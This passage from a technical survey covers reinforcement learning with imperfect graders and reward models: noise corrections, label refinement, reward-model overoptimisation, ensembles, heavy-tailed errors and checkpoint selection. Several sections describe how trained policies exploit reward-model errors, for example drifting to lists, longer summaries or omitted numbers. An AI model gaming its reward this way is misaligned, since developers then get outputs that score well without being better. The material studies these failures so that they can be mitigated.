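The effects were larger with artificial noise. In the stress test where the FNR depended on the answer's format, uncorrected training lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the backward correction raised it to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%. In another test, uncorrected training with noisy rewards lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on the general knowledge test MMLU from 60.7% to 50.0%, and its score on the science test ARC-Challenge from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, both scores stayed within about half a point of the untrained model's.

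These gaps are larger than the theory of random errors predicts. J was at least 0.35 for every format in the stress test, which should slow learning without reversing it, and other experiments found that random errors at similar rates did little damage. The uncorrected runs probably became unstable for some other reason that the corrected versions avoided. A run on the noisy rewards with the same baseline and scale, but without the error rates, would show how much the rates contribute, but the main synthetic experiment doesn't include such a run among its five conditions.

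### When the labels are wrong

Both corrections assume that errors are random and that the developer knows how often they occur. Wrong answer keys violate the first assumption because they make the grader reliable on some tasks and misleading on others.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on data in which half the answer keys were wrong, using GRPO and five alternatives. These were the forward correction, which they gave the true noise rate, Dr. GRPO, DAPO, SAPO (which adapts the clipping) and TIS (which corrects for differences between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them). None beat GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and none achieved a higher pass@k. All scored 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO trained with clean keys, including a gap of over 3% on MATH-500.

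For the forward correction, this result may have been unavoidable. Zhu and Kang report that all their algorithms used GRPO's advantage estimator, and the only setting they list as specific to the forward correction's advantages is the noise rate. If the weights went through the usual normalisation, they cancelled out. The runs also had no KL penalty and made a single update per batch, so a uniform change in reward strength could have affected almost nothing else. The forward-corrected run would then have been plain GRPO, and we can learn little from its failure about the version Cai and colleagues describe.

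Even without the cancellation, one overall error rate can't repair a wrong key. Suppose the correct answer is 12 and the key says 14. With an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.5, the backward correction gives a reward of 2.25 to rollouts that answer 14 and −0.25 to those that answer 12. The wrong answer still gets the higher reward, and the gap has grown from 1 to 2.5. Reversing the order would require a separate, negative J for this task, but the developer would have to discover that the key is wrong to know that, and could then more simply replace the key.

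Zhu and Kang also tested real annotation errors, using the 600 database questions they had rechecked. They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Training on the original annotations gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. With the forward correction, the gap was 5.1% to 16.3%.

### Repairing labels during training

*Online Label Refinement* (OLR) is a method for finding wrong labels in the answer key by using the policy's own answers. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish *active* wrong labels, which the policy produces and is wrongly rewarded for, from *inactive* ones, which it never produces.

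The method relies on an early phase of training in which the policy gets better even at problems with wrong labels, because skills from the correctly labelled problems carry over. After about five passes through the data, OLR replaces a problem's label with the policy's most common answer if two conditions hold:

- The share of rollouts that give the most common answer has been rising by more than a set threshold.
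- The current most common answer is also the one that has been most common over the whole history of training.

In a run with 50% active wrong labels, the selected answers were right more than 90% of the time. Dropping either condition reduced this accuracy by about 20%. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks before training, on 800 problems:

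| Wrong labels | Inactive: GRPO | Inactive: with OLR | Active: GRPO | Active: with OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

OLR helped in every setting. It also beat training on the most common answer without any labels, which reached 36.9%, so even labels that are half wrong contain useful information. The size of the gains is less certain. GRPO reached 44.5% with 720 correct labels, in the first row of the table, but only 40.5% in a larger experiment with 2,000 correct labels and 2,000 inactive wrong ones. Something other than the labels must therefore be able to shift these scores by several points.

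The theory behind OLR assumes that the policy is initially more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. This assumption fails for the most damaging wrong keys, those that match the model's most common mistake. Training on such a key makes the mistake more common, as in the confirmation loop that Zhu and Kang describe. The mistake is then the most common answer and is stable and rising, so it meets both of OLR's conditions, and OLR keeps the wrong key. The experiments may have tested an easier case, because Yang and colleagues drew the active wrong labels from the policy's current rollouts, so a problem's wrong label could change during training.

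OLR also needs answers it can count. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so a coding version would have to group programs by behaviour, for example their outputs on the same inputs.

### A stronger value estimate

*VRPO* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) improves the baseline instead of correcting the labels. GRPO estimates the baseline from only a few rollouts. A *value model*, like the second network in PPO, can use all of its training data, which averages out random errors.

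VRPO adds extra training objectives and an *information bottleneck* to this network. The objectives are based on the entropy and perplexity that a frozen language model assigns to the text, two measures of that model's uncertainty. The bottleneck limits how much of the text's information the value model can use, so that it relies mainly on the words that matter for the reward. Zhu and colleagues report that VRPO consistently outperformed PPO and GRPO on dialogue, mathematics and science questions.

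However, a value model learns from the same grader as the policy. With enough data, it predicts the average *graded* reward, so it would reproduce a systematic error such as the one in the odd-length tests.

### What a better grader costs

The backward and forward corrections add almost no computation. Yang and colleagues describe OLR's overhead as nearly negligible, although the policy first has to train on the wrong labels for several epochs. In one run of roughly 90,000 rollouts, the appeals procedure called a small model about 8,000 times. VRPO needs more computation because it brings back the second network that GRPO was designed to avoid and adds a frozen language model.

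A better grader can cost more, but it adds information. In the two-option bandit, the number of trials needed grows with 1/J², so raising J from 0.6 to 0.9 cuts it by more than half, while dividing the rewards by J leaves it unchanged. For the database questions, one researcher proposed each correction and another checked it, and 600 questions were enough to produce the gains of 5.7% to 12.1%. Cai and colleagues found that their method helped even with a stronger checker, raising average accuracy from 30.7% to 33.5%. But they kept adding artificial errors at the same rates in that test, so it doesn't show how much a correction helps once better grading has removed most of the errors.

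Estimating the error rates also takes some of the same work as improving the grader. If a person checks the grader's verdicts on 100 right and 100 wrong rollouts and finds an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 10%, the estimate of J is 0.6, give or take 0.11. That person has also seen 30 correct answers that the grader rejected. If most of them are decimals where the answer key has a fraction, a small change to the grader will prevent that error in every later rollout.

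## Learned reward models and their uncertainty

Correcting a grader's errors requires knowing its error rates, which are defined only when each response is clearly right or wrong. Tasks such as summarising a document or giving advice lack clearly right answers, so developers usually train a reward model on human comparisons of responses. The reward model's errors vary between responses and tend to be largest on responses unlike its training data. If the model could also estimate the uncertainty of each score, developers could give uncertain scores less weight in training.

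### Fitting scores to comparisons

To collect comparisons, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. The *Bradley-Terry* formula, from a 1952 statistics paper, converts a difference in reward into a probability:

P(people prefer y₂ to y₁) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₂ − r₁))),

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

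A reward model is typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's score down, with a strength equal to the probability the model assigned to the opposite choice. The push is 0.12 if the model assigned 88% to the choice the person made, and 0.73 if it assigned only 27%.

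Random mistakes by raters do limited harm. Suppose one response is clearly better, but raters accidentally pick the other a quarter of the time. The difference in reward that best fits their choices is ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If they make mistakes 40% of the time, it falls to about 0.4. As with random errors in a pass-or-fail grader, the difference shrinks but keeps its sign as long as most choices are right. If raters share a preference for something irrelevant, such as length, the sign can reverse, and more comparisons won't correct it.

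The formula depends only on differences, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt changes nothing. GRPO also removes such a constant when it subtracts the group mean. But the constant matters when developers combine several reward models. Suppose model P scores two responses 5 and 4, and model Q scores them 1 and 2. The lower score always comes from Q, so taking the minimum ignores P. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each comparison close to zero.

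### Why the errors grow during training

Comparisons constrain the reward model's scores only on responses similar to the ones people compared. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. A policy that learns to write ever longer answers then leaves the range of lengths in which longer answers were better.

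Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much reward models differ outside their training data. They pretrained a small language model five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models per task. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the mid-sized models averaged 69.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty. Accuracy on held-out comparisons is therefore a poor guide to a model's reliability on the responses that training will produce.

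### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. Human labels are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, either with PPO or by *best-of-n* sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell, a decline they called *overoptimisation*.

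The curves depend on the distance between the starting policy and the optimised one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score R follows

best-of-n: R = d · (a − c·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − c·ln d),

where the constants a and c depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, R peaks at d = a/(2c) and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. With a = 1 and c = 0.2, for example, the peak is a gain of 1.25 at d = 2.5. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that peak takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

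Larger proxies had smaller values of c. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered little, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

Independent random noise can't explain the decline. If the proxy score is the gold score plus normally distributed noise, and gold scores are normally distributed too, then each extra point of proxy score is worth

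Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

points of gold score on average. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, that is 0.8 points. Optimisation is then less efficient but never harmful. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a relationship such as the one between length and quality breaks down.

Retraining the proxy on new comparisons from the current policy should reduce this damage. If k rounds of retraining divide the distance d equally, and a and c stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gold score of c·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

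The same rise and fall has since appeared in direct alignment methods such as DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which train the policy on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them well. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove overoptimisation and may have made it worse. The effect of the amount of preference data is still unclear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied this amount without finding an explicit law.

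In every experiment with a gold model, the labels match the final score by construction. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out cases where people's choices don't reflect what they want.

### Ensembles and lower confidence bounds

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained for the same task, usually with different random seeds. When its members disagree, at least some must be wrong, so the spread of their scores is a rough measure of uncertainty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the mean minus the standard deviation. Doubling all the scores doubles their mean and standard deviation but quadruples their variance, so a suitable λ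 for the variance penalty depends on the scale of the rewards.

Take three responses and five reward models:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.4, 1.6, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.44 | 1.50 |
| Bad, but fools one model | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.00 | −2.50 |
| Bad, but fools all five | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.44 | 2.50 |

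The mean ranks the response that fools one model above the good response, while the three cautious rules rank it below. All four rules give the highest score to the response that fools every model.

Coste and colleagues used a set-up similar to that of Gao and colleagues, but in some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Their ensembles had five members. When PPO maximised the ensemble's mean reward under this noise, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold during training, which suggests that the policy was exploiting individual models. With a variance penalty of λ = 0.1, it grew by only about 20%. Maximising the ensemble's minimum reward and penalising variance both reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it without noticeably lowering the final score. Preventing it with a single reward model required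 a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which substantially lowered the final score.

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic about ensembles. The rule for combining the members' scores made little difference, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was generally worse than the others. Whether the members shared pretraining mattered more. In best-of-n selection of summaries with their largest reward models, an average single model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with different pretraining seeds. Even ensembles with different pretraining seeds did not eliminate overoptimisation.

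The two studies got their labels from different sources. Coste and colleagues used the gold model both to label the comparisons and to judge the final policy, so the only labelling errors were random reversals. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, and found more overoptimisation when the judge was a language model not trained on those comparisons than when it was a reward model trained on them. Their result is probably closer to what a developer should expect in practice.

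Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules of Coste and colleagues from a single formula. They imagine an adversary that can change the distribution of possible rewards but pays for moving it away from the reward model's estimate. The cautious reward is then

−β · ln(average of e^(−r/β)),

where β is the adversary's price. When β is very large, the formula gives the mean, and when β is close to 0, it gives the minimum. If the possible rewards are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β), a variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For the response that fools one model, β = 1 gives 0.72, between the minimum of 0.4 and the mean of 2.0. The normal approximation gives −2.5, which is lower than any of the five scores, because a single outlier of 8.0 is nothing like a normal distribution.

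Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune λ. They allow for separate values, and they ran no experiments of their own. Experiments by Coste and colleagues give reason to doubt the suggestion. With their KL penalty of 0.01, it would imply λ = 50, which is 500 times the 0.1 they used in their PPO run. Hahami and colleagues also point out that a variance estimate from five ensemble members typically has an error of about 71%.

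### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

An ensemble of five separate reward models needs about five times as much computation and memory as one model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore argues for uncertainty estimates that developers can add to any trained reward model. Ensembles can also need less computation and memory if their members share most of the network and each has its own final layer, or if each member is trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of parameters. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than ensembles with separate final layers.

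*Weight averaging* turns the ensemble into one model. Ramé and colleagues proposed it for reward models in 2024 as WARM. Developers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained model, average each parameter across them, and use only the resulting model. If the models' parameters differ only slightly, the score changes almost linearly with the parameters, so the averaged model's score is close to the mean of the individual models' scores. According to *UMM-RM*, the benefit is greater reliability on unfamiliar data.

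The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model, but it gives only one score, so training can't subtract a margin based on how much the members disagree. Where the linear approximation holds, averaging five members leaves a fifth of any error made by only one of them. The members must also share pretraining, because otherwise the same parameter can have different roles in different models. This rules out the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

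A *Bayesian last layer* estimates uncertainty with only one network. It treats the weights of the final layer as uncertain and calculates how much that uncertainty affects each score. A response with features that were rare in the comparisons gets a wide margin of uncertainty, like a bandit option with few pulls. However, the margin can't reflect a relevant feature that the network doesn't represent.

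Other methods calibrate the margins on held-out data. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses *conformal prediction*, which sets the width of an interval so that it contains a chosen share of held-out results, such as 90%. Training then adjusts GRPO's advantages according to the uncertainty of each reward, instead of treating all rewards in a group as equally reliable. The paper reports better calibration and less reward hacking on three preference datasets. But the usual guarantee for conformal prediction requires new data to resemble the held-out data, and the policy's responses resemble that data less as training continues.

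*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method that lowers rewards when the model is uncertain or annotators disagree. It reports 93.6% fewer reward hacking incidents in grid worlds, but the experiments used grids and simulated robots, not language models. *RewardUQ* (2026) provides a common framework for comparing uncertainty estimates and examines how they depend on model design and training settings. Such comparisons are useful because lowering a reward in proportion to a poor uncertainty estimate can do more harm than good.

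### Staying close to the starting policy

A KL penalty instead limits the damage by keeping the policy near responses like those the reward model was probably trained on. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping training early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with and without the penalty. They warn that this result may depend on training settings.

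*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The policy can then earn a huge expected reward from very rare responses that the reward model greatly overrates, while almost all its responses stay the same.

Suppose that under the starting policy the probability of a score above x is 1/x³. If a new policy gives 1% of its probability to responses that score above 1,000, the expected score rises by about 15 and the KL divergence is about 0.15. If it instead gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to responses that score above a million, the gain is still about 15, but the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003. No fixed KL penalty coefficient can prevent this, because the KL divergence shrinks towards zero while the gain stays the same. If these high-scoring responses are worthless, the true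 reward doesn't improve.

With light tails, the policy gains much less reward for a given KL divergence. If the probability of a score above x is e^(−x), the same two changes raise the expected reward by about 10, but each requires a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, and true reward is unbounded but also light-tailed, then weakening the penalty can make true reward as large as desired.

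They prove that the harmful policies exist, but not that training will find them. In the example, responses that score above 1,000 have a starting probability of one in a billion, so a training run would almost never sample one. The problem can't occur when rewards are bounded, as they are with a pass-or-fail test suite. GRPO also gives partial protection because it limits the advantage of any single rollout.

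Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models and found score distributions that looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text with unusually high scores, but the texts they found were too improbable to be worth producing. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise its expected reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so it doesn't rule out more extreme scores.

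If errors are light-tailed, the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues saw needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors depend on the quality of the response. In one of their examples, true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 get a random error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others are scored accurately. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. But a score above 4 is more than 500 times as likely to come from one of these mediocre responses as from one whose true reward is above 4, so selecting for higher and higher scores brings the average true reward back towards 0.

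### Choosing among many samples

Best-of-n sampling doesn't train the policy, but it can also exploit rare errors. Suppose a reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the policy's responses. If all of the error falls on one response with probability 1/n, that response can be overrated by ε·√n, since (1/n) × (ε√n)² = ε². A set of n samples has at least a 63% chance of including it. With ε = 0.1, the response can be overrated by 1 at n = 100 and by 10 at n = 10,000, if the reward scale allows it.

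*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that this kind of loss can occur in the worst case by constructing a problem in which best-of-n falls short of the best policy by at least about 0.17 × ε × √n. A model with a small average error can therefore still be unsafe to optimise against, and the risk grows with the number of samples.

A developer can be cautious by choosing the sample with the highest lower bound on its estimated reward. Coste and colleagues did this with up to 12,500 samples per prompt. With 25% of labels reversed, selecting by the ensemble's mean eventually lowered the gold score, but selecting by its minimum or with a variance penalty of λ = 0.5 did not. Ensembles improved the final score over the average for single reward models by up to about 75% with label noise and 30% without it.

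Developers can also limit the search without estimating uncertainty. One way is quantilising, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of responses. If that share is 1%, no response becomes more than 100 times as likely as before, so the expected size of the error is at most √100 × ε, or 10ε, however many samples the developer draws.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still train a policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) shows that learning speed depends on *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the responses that the policy currently produces. It defines accuracy as the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, regardless of how far apart their scores are, so an accurate model can still have low reward variance.

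Suppose a policy chooses equally often among four responses, and a developer can train it with model P or model Q:

| Response | True reward | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.0 | 0.52 | 1.0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| d | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.0 |

P ranks all six pairs correctly, while Q reverses b and c. But the variance of the rewards is 0.000125 for P and 0.17 for Q. With a plain policy-gradient update, Q initially raises true reward about 18 times as fast as P, because the gap between its rewards for the best and worst responses is much larger. Over a long run, P would still lead to the better policy, since Q gives c a much higher reward than b.

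Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance. The variance from P is 1,360 times smaller, so the lower limit on the time is about 11 times higher. The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might separate the varied answers of a weak policy well but give nearly equal scores to everything a strong policy writes. The best reward model for one policy may therefore train another slowly.

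Multiplying all of P's scores by 40 would make them about as spread out as Q's, so Razin and colleagues normalise the scale before comparing models. GRPO goes further and divides by the standard deviation within each group. In this example, that would reverse the result, and the policy would learn about twice as fast from P as from Q. Razin and colleagues nevertheless report that their conclusions held in experiments with GRPO. One possible reason is that the division magnifies small errors as well as small differences. If P's scores had random errors of 0.02, they would often rank b above a or c above b, and GRPO would compute full-sized advantages from those wrong rankings.

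### When to be cautious and when to be optimistic

The rules for ensembles subtract a margin for uncertainty, while UCB algorithms add one. The two are compatible because the ensemble rules are for deciding which rewards to trust in training, and UCB is for deciding which responses to learn more about.

Suppose an ensemble gives response A a mean score of 2.0 with a spread of 1.0, and response B a mean of 1.6 with a spread of 0.2:

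| Response | Mean − spread | Mean + spread |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.8 |

For training, the lower bound ranks B above A. If A is overrated, training on it will reinforce it repeatedly, and the rewards won't show the mistake. For data collection, the upper bound selects A for people to grade. If A turns out to be bad, the mistake has used up only one label, which also helps correct the reward model.

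Suppose people's grades have a random error of 0.5 and all the uncertainties are normally distributed. If they give A a grade of 0.8, its estimate falls to about 1.04 with a spread of 0.45, which puts A below B on both bounds. If they give it 2.4, its estimate rises to 2.32 with the same spread. Its lower bound is then 1.87, so training can safely prefer A. In this second case, without the optimistic choice of what to grade, the cautious rule would have kept rejecting A even though it was better than B.

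Hahami and colleagues' formula also has an optimistic version, which adds σ²/(2β) to the mean instead of subtracting it as the cautious version does. With β = 1, the cautious rewards are 1.50 for A and 1.58 for B, and the optimistic rewards are 2.50 for A and 1.62 for B.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) applied this idea to human comparisons. It represents uncertainty with an *epistemic neural network*, which can produce many plausible reward functions. *Double Thompson sampling* draws two of these functions and finds the best response under each. People then compare the two responses. For A and B, each draw would rate A higher about 65% of the time, so two draws would pick different responses about 45% of the time. This method reached a high level of performance with far fewer comparisons than a method that ignored uncertainty.

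*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) updates the reward model and the policy as new choices arrive, and selects comparisons that are likely to be informative. It reports large data savings and projects that they will grow with the number of comparisons. It also adds a small positive amount to each reward signal, so the savings don't come only from better exploration.

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) builds optimism into DPO's training objective instead of estimating uncertainty separately. This is possible because DPO treats the change in a response's probability relative to the starting policy as its reward. The paper proves that the method uses comparisons efficiently even when the reward function is complex. It leaves more general models of human preference to future work.

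All these methods assume that a new label is informative. If raters can't tell a correct proof from a convincing wrong one, their labels provide almost no information about whether a proof the reward model is uncertain about is correct.

### A bias that every model shares

Let member i of an ensemble give the score

score = true reward + shared bias + individual error of i.

Averaging the members' predictions reduces their individual errors but not their shared bias. The spread measures only the individual errors, so a lower bound based on it subtracts the same amount whether the shared bias is large or small. With five members and normally distributed individual errors, the minimum is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, whatever the bias is. Averaging the members' weights doesn't remove the bias either, because every member has it.

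Eisenstein and colleagues observed this in practice. In their dialogue data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble of reward models, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. In one task, summaries doubled in length. In another, where the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which reduced the risk of getting a detail wrong. The reward models in the ensemble favoured the same changes, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem.

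A small reward bias shared by many responses can overcome a KL penalty. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy weights each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward. If lists are otherwise no better or worse than other responses, a bias of only 2.44β in their favor raises their share from 8% to 50%. At β = 0.1, that is about a quarter of a point of reward. The errors don't have to be heavy-tailed, because lists already made up 8% of responses before training.

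Choosing the highest-scoring sample is just as vulnerable to bias in the reward model. If the bias is large enough for any list to outscore any other response, best-of-16 will return a list 74% of the time, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 samples is a list. Reward variance can also make a biased reward model look better, because a bias that separates lists from other responses increases the variance. The policy then learns the preference for lists faster.

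More labels may correct the bias, depending on its source. In the dialogue data, people showed no clear preference for lists, so the bias probably came from how the models generalised. Comparing lists with ordinary answers of similar quality would then correct it. Selection by upper bound might send lists for grading because their mean scores are high. A method that selects responses on which the models disagree, however, gives no priority to lists, and if both draws of double Thompson sampling pick lists, the comparison gives little information about whether their extra score is justified. A response that all the models underrate is even less likely to reach a human rater, since both its mean and its spread are low.

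Eisenstein and colleagues warn that epistemic neural networks may also underestimate uncertainty far from their training data. They recommend uncertainty estimates that explicitly account for how far a response is from the responses people compared. A developer can also have people compare a random sample of the policy's current responses, including those that every model scores with confidence.

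If the raters themselves prefer lists regardless of content, even random sampling won't help, because each new comparison supports the bias and the models' uncertainty shrinks around the wrong value. Correcting the bias requires a different source of information, such as raters who check the content of each answer against a reference.

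## Choosing a checkpoint with an imperfect grader

Grading errors matter again after training, when developers compare the saved checkpoints and keep the one with the highest score. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* reports the best and final scores of its runs on the short Python tasks in MBPP, always measured by running the tests without added errors:

| Model | Rewards in training | Runs | Best score | Final score |
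|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B | clean | 3 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 8B | clean | 4 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | clean | 2 | 0.658 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% of groups flipped | 1 | 0.651 | 0.542 |

With clean rewards, Llama 3.1 8B peaked at around step 59 and ended 15 points lower, so a team that kept the final checkpoint would have lost a much better model. That gap is too large to be luck. A score on the 90 validation problems has a standard error of at most about 5.3 points, so even if a dozen equally good checkpoints had each been scored on a separate set of 90 problems, the best score would exceed the average by only about 9 points. The gaps of about two points for GLM4 and Qwen3 are small enough to be luck.

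The choice of which score to report also reverses the comparison between the two Llama rows. The run with noisy rewards beat the clean runs by final score but was slightly worse by best score. With only three runs in total, neither result is strong evidence. The paper also warns that some runs had more chances than others to reach a high best score, and that it had no untouched test set.

### The winner's curse

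The *winner's curse* is the upward bias in the measured score of a candidate selected because that score was high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for its size. If the checkpoints' true scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, and testing adds independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation e, then the measured scores have standard deviation σ = √(s² + e²). The share of their variance that comes from differences in true scores is h² = s²/σ².

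1. On average, a share h² of any checkpoint's measured lead over the average is real. The rest is luck, which a new test would not repeat.
2. The highest measured score is on average σk above the average, where k is the expected maximum of that many standard normal draws. For 4, 8 and 16 checkpoints, k is 1.03, 1.42 and 1.77.
3. The winner's true lead is therefore h²σk on average, and its measured lead overstates this by (1 − h²)σk.

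Suppose eight checkpoints have true accuracies around 70%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each is tested on 400 separate items. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 400), or 2.29 points. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of σ = √(1² + 2.29²) = 2.5 points, and true differences account for h² = 1/6.25 = 0.16 of their variance. The highest of eight normally distributed scores is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores 2.5 × 1.42 = 3.6 points above average. Its true accuracy is only 0.16 × 3.6 = 0.6 points above average, so its score overstates its lead by 3.0 points.

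Choosing the winner is still better than choosing at random. If the developer knew the true accuracies, the best of the eight would be 1.4 points above average, so the noisy test captures 40% of the possible gain. More items help with both problems:

| Items per checkpoint | Winner's apparent lead | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.3 | 6.4 |
| 400 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,600 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
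| 10,000 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Comparing more checkpoints increases the overstatement. With 16 checkpoints and 400 items each, the best score rises by another 0.9 points, but only 0.14 points of that are real improvement. A training method can therefore look better than another just because its runs were longer or its developers evaluated them more often.

### Testing all checkpoints on the same items

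Developers usually test all checkpoints on the same items. If the items happen to be easy, every score goes up and the ranking doesn't change. The choice depends only on the items that some checkpoints get right and others get wrong.

Suppose any two of the eight checkpoints differ in this way on 10% of the 400 items. The error that can affect the ranking then has a standard deviation of √(0.10 / 2 / 400), or 1.1 points instead of 2.3. The winner looks 2.1 points better than average but is actually 0.9 points better. The rest of the error, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points, raises or lowers all eight scores by the same amount. This shared error doesn't affect the choice, but the accuracy the developer reports for the chosen checkpoint can still be off by that much.

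### How much selection gains in real runs

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the winner's curse in language models. The models learned by imitating example answers, without reinforcement learning, in 75 runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. The researchers split the test questions in half in 200 different ways and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the final checkpoint by an average of 1.33 points on that half, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to +0.34).

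They also tested selection with a separate validation set in 60 runs on mathematics. Increasing the set from 32 questions to about 310 improved the selected checkpoint's accuracy by 0.32 points, but it still beat the final checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with an interval of about a third of a point either way. The selected checkpoint was more accurate than the final one in 9 of 19 configurations and less accurate in 10. In 12 new runs on common-sense questions, selection with 1,024 validation questions gave a similar result, a gain of 0.09 points over the final checkpoint.

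The final checkpoint is harder to beat than the average one because training usually improves a model. Choosing by validation loss, which measures how improbable the reference answers are under the model, would have given worse results than keeping the final checkpoint. On the mathematics runs, the score would have been 0.7 points lower.

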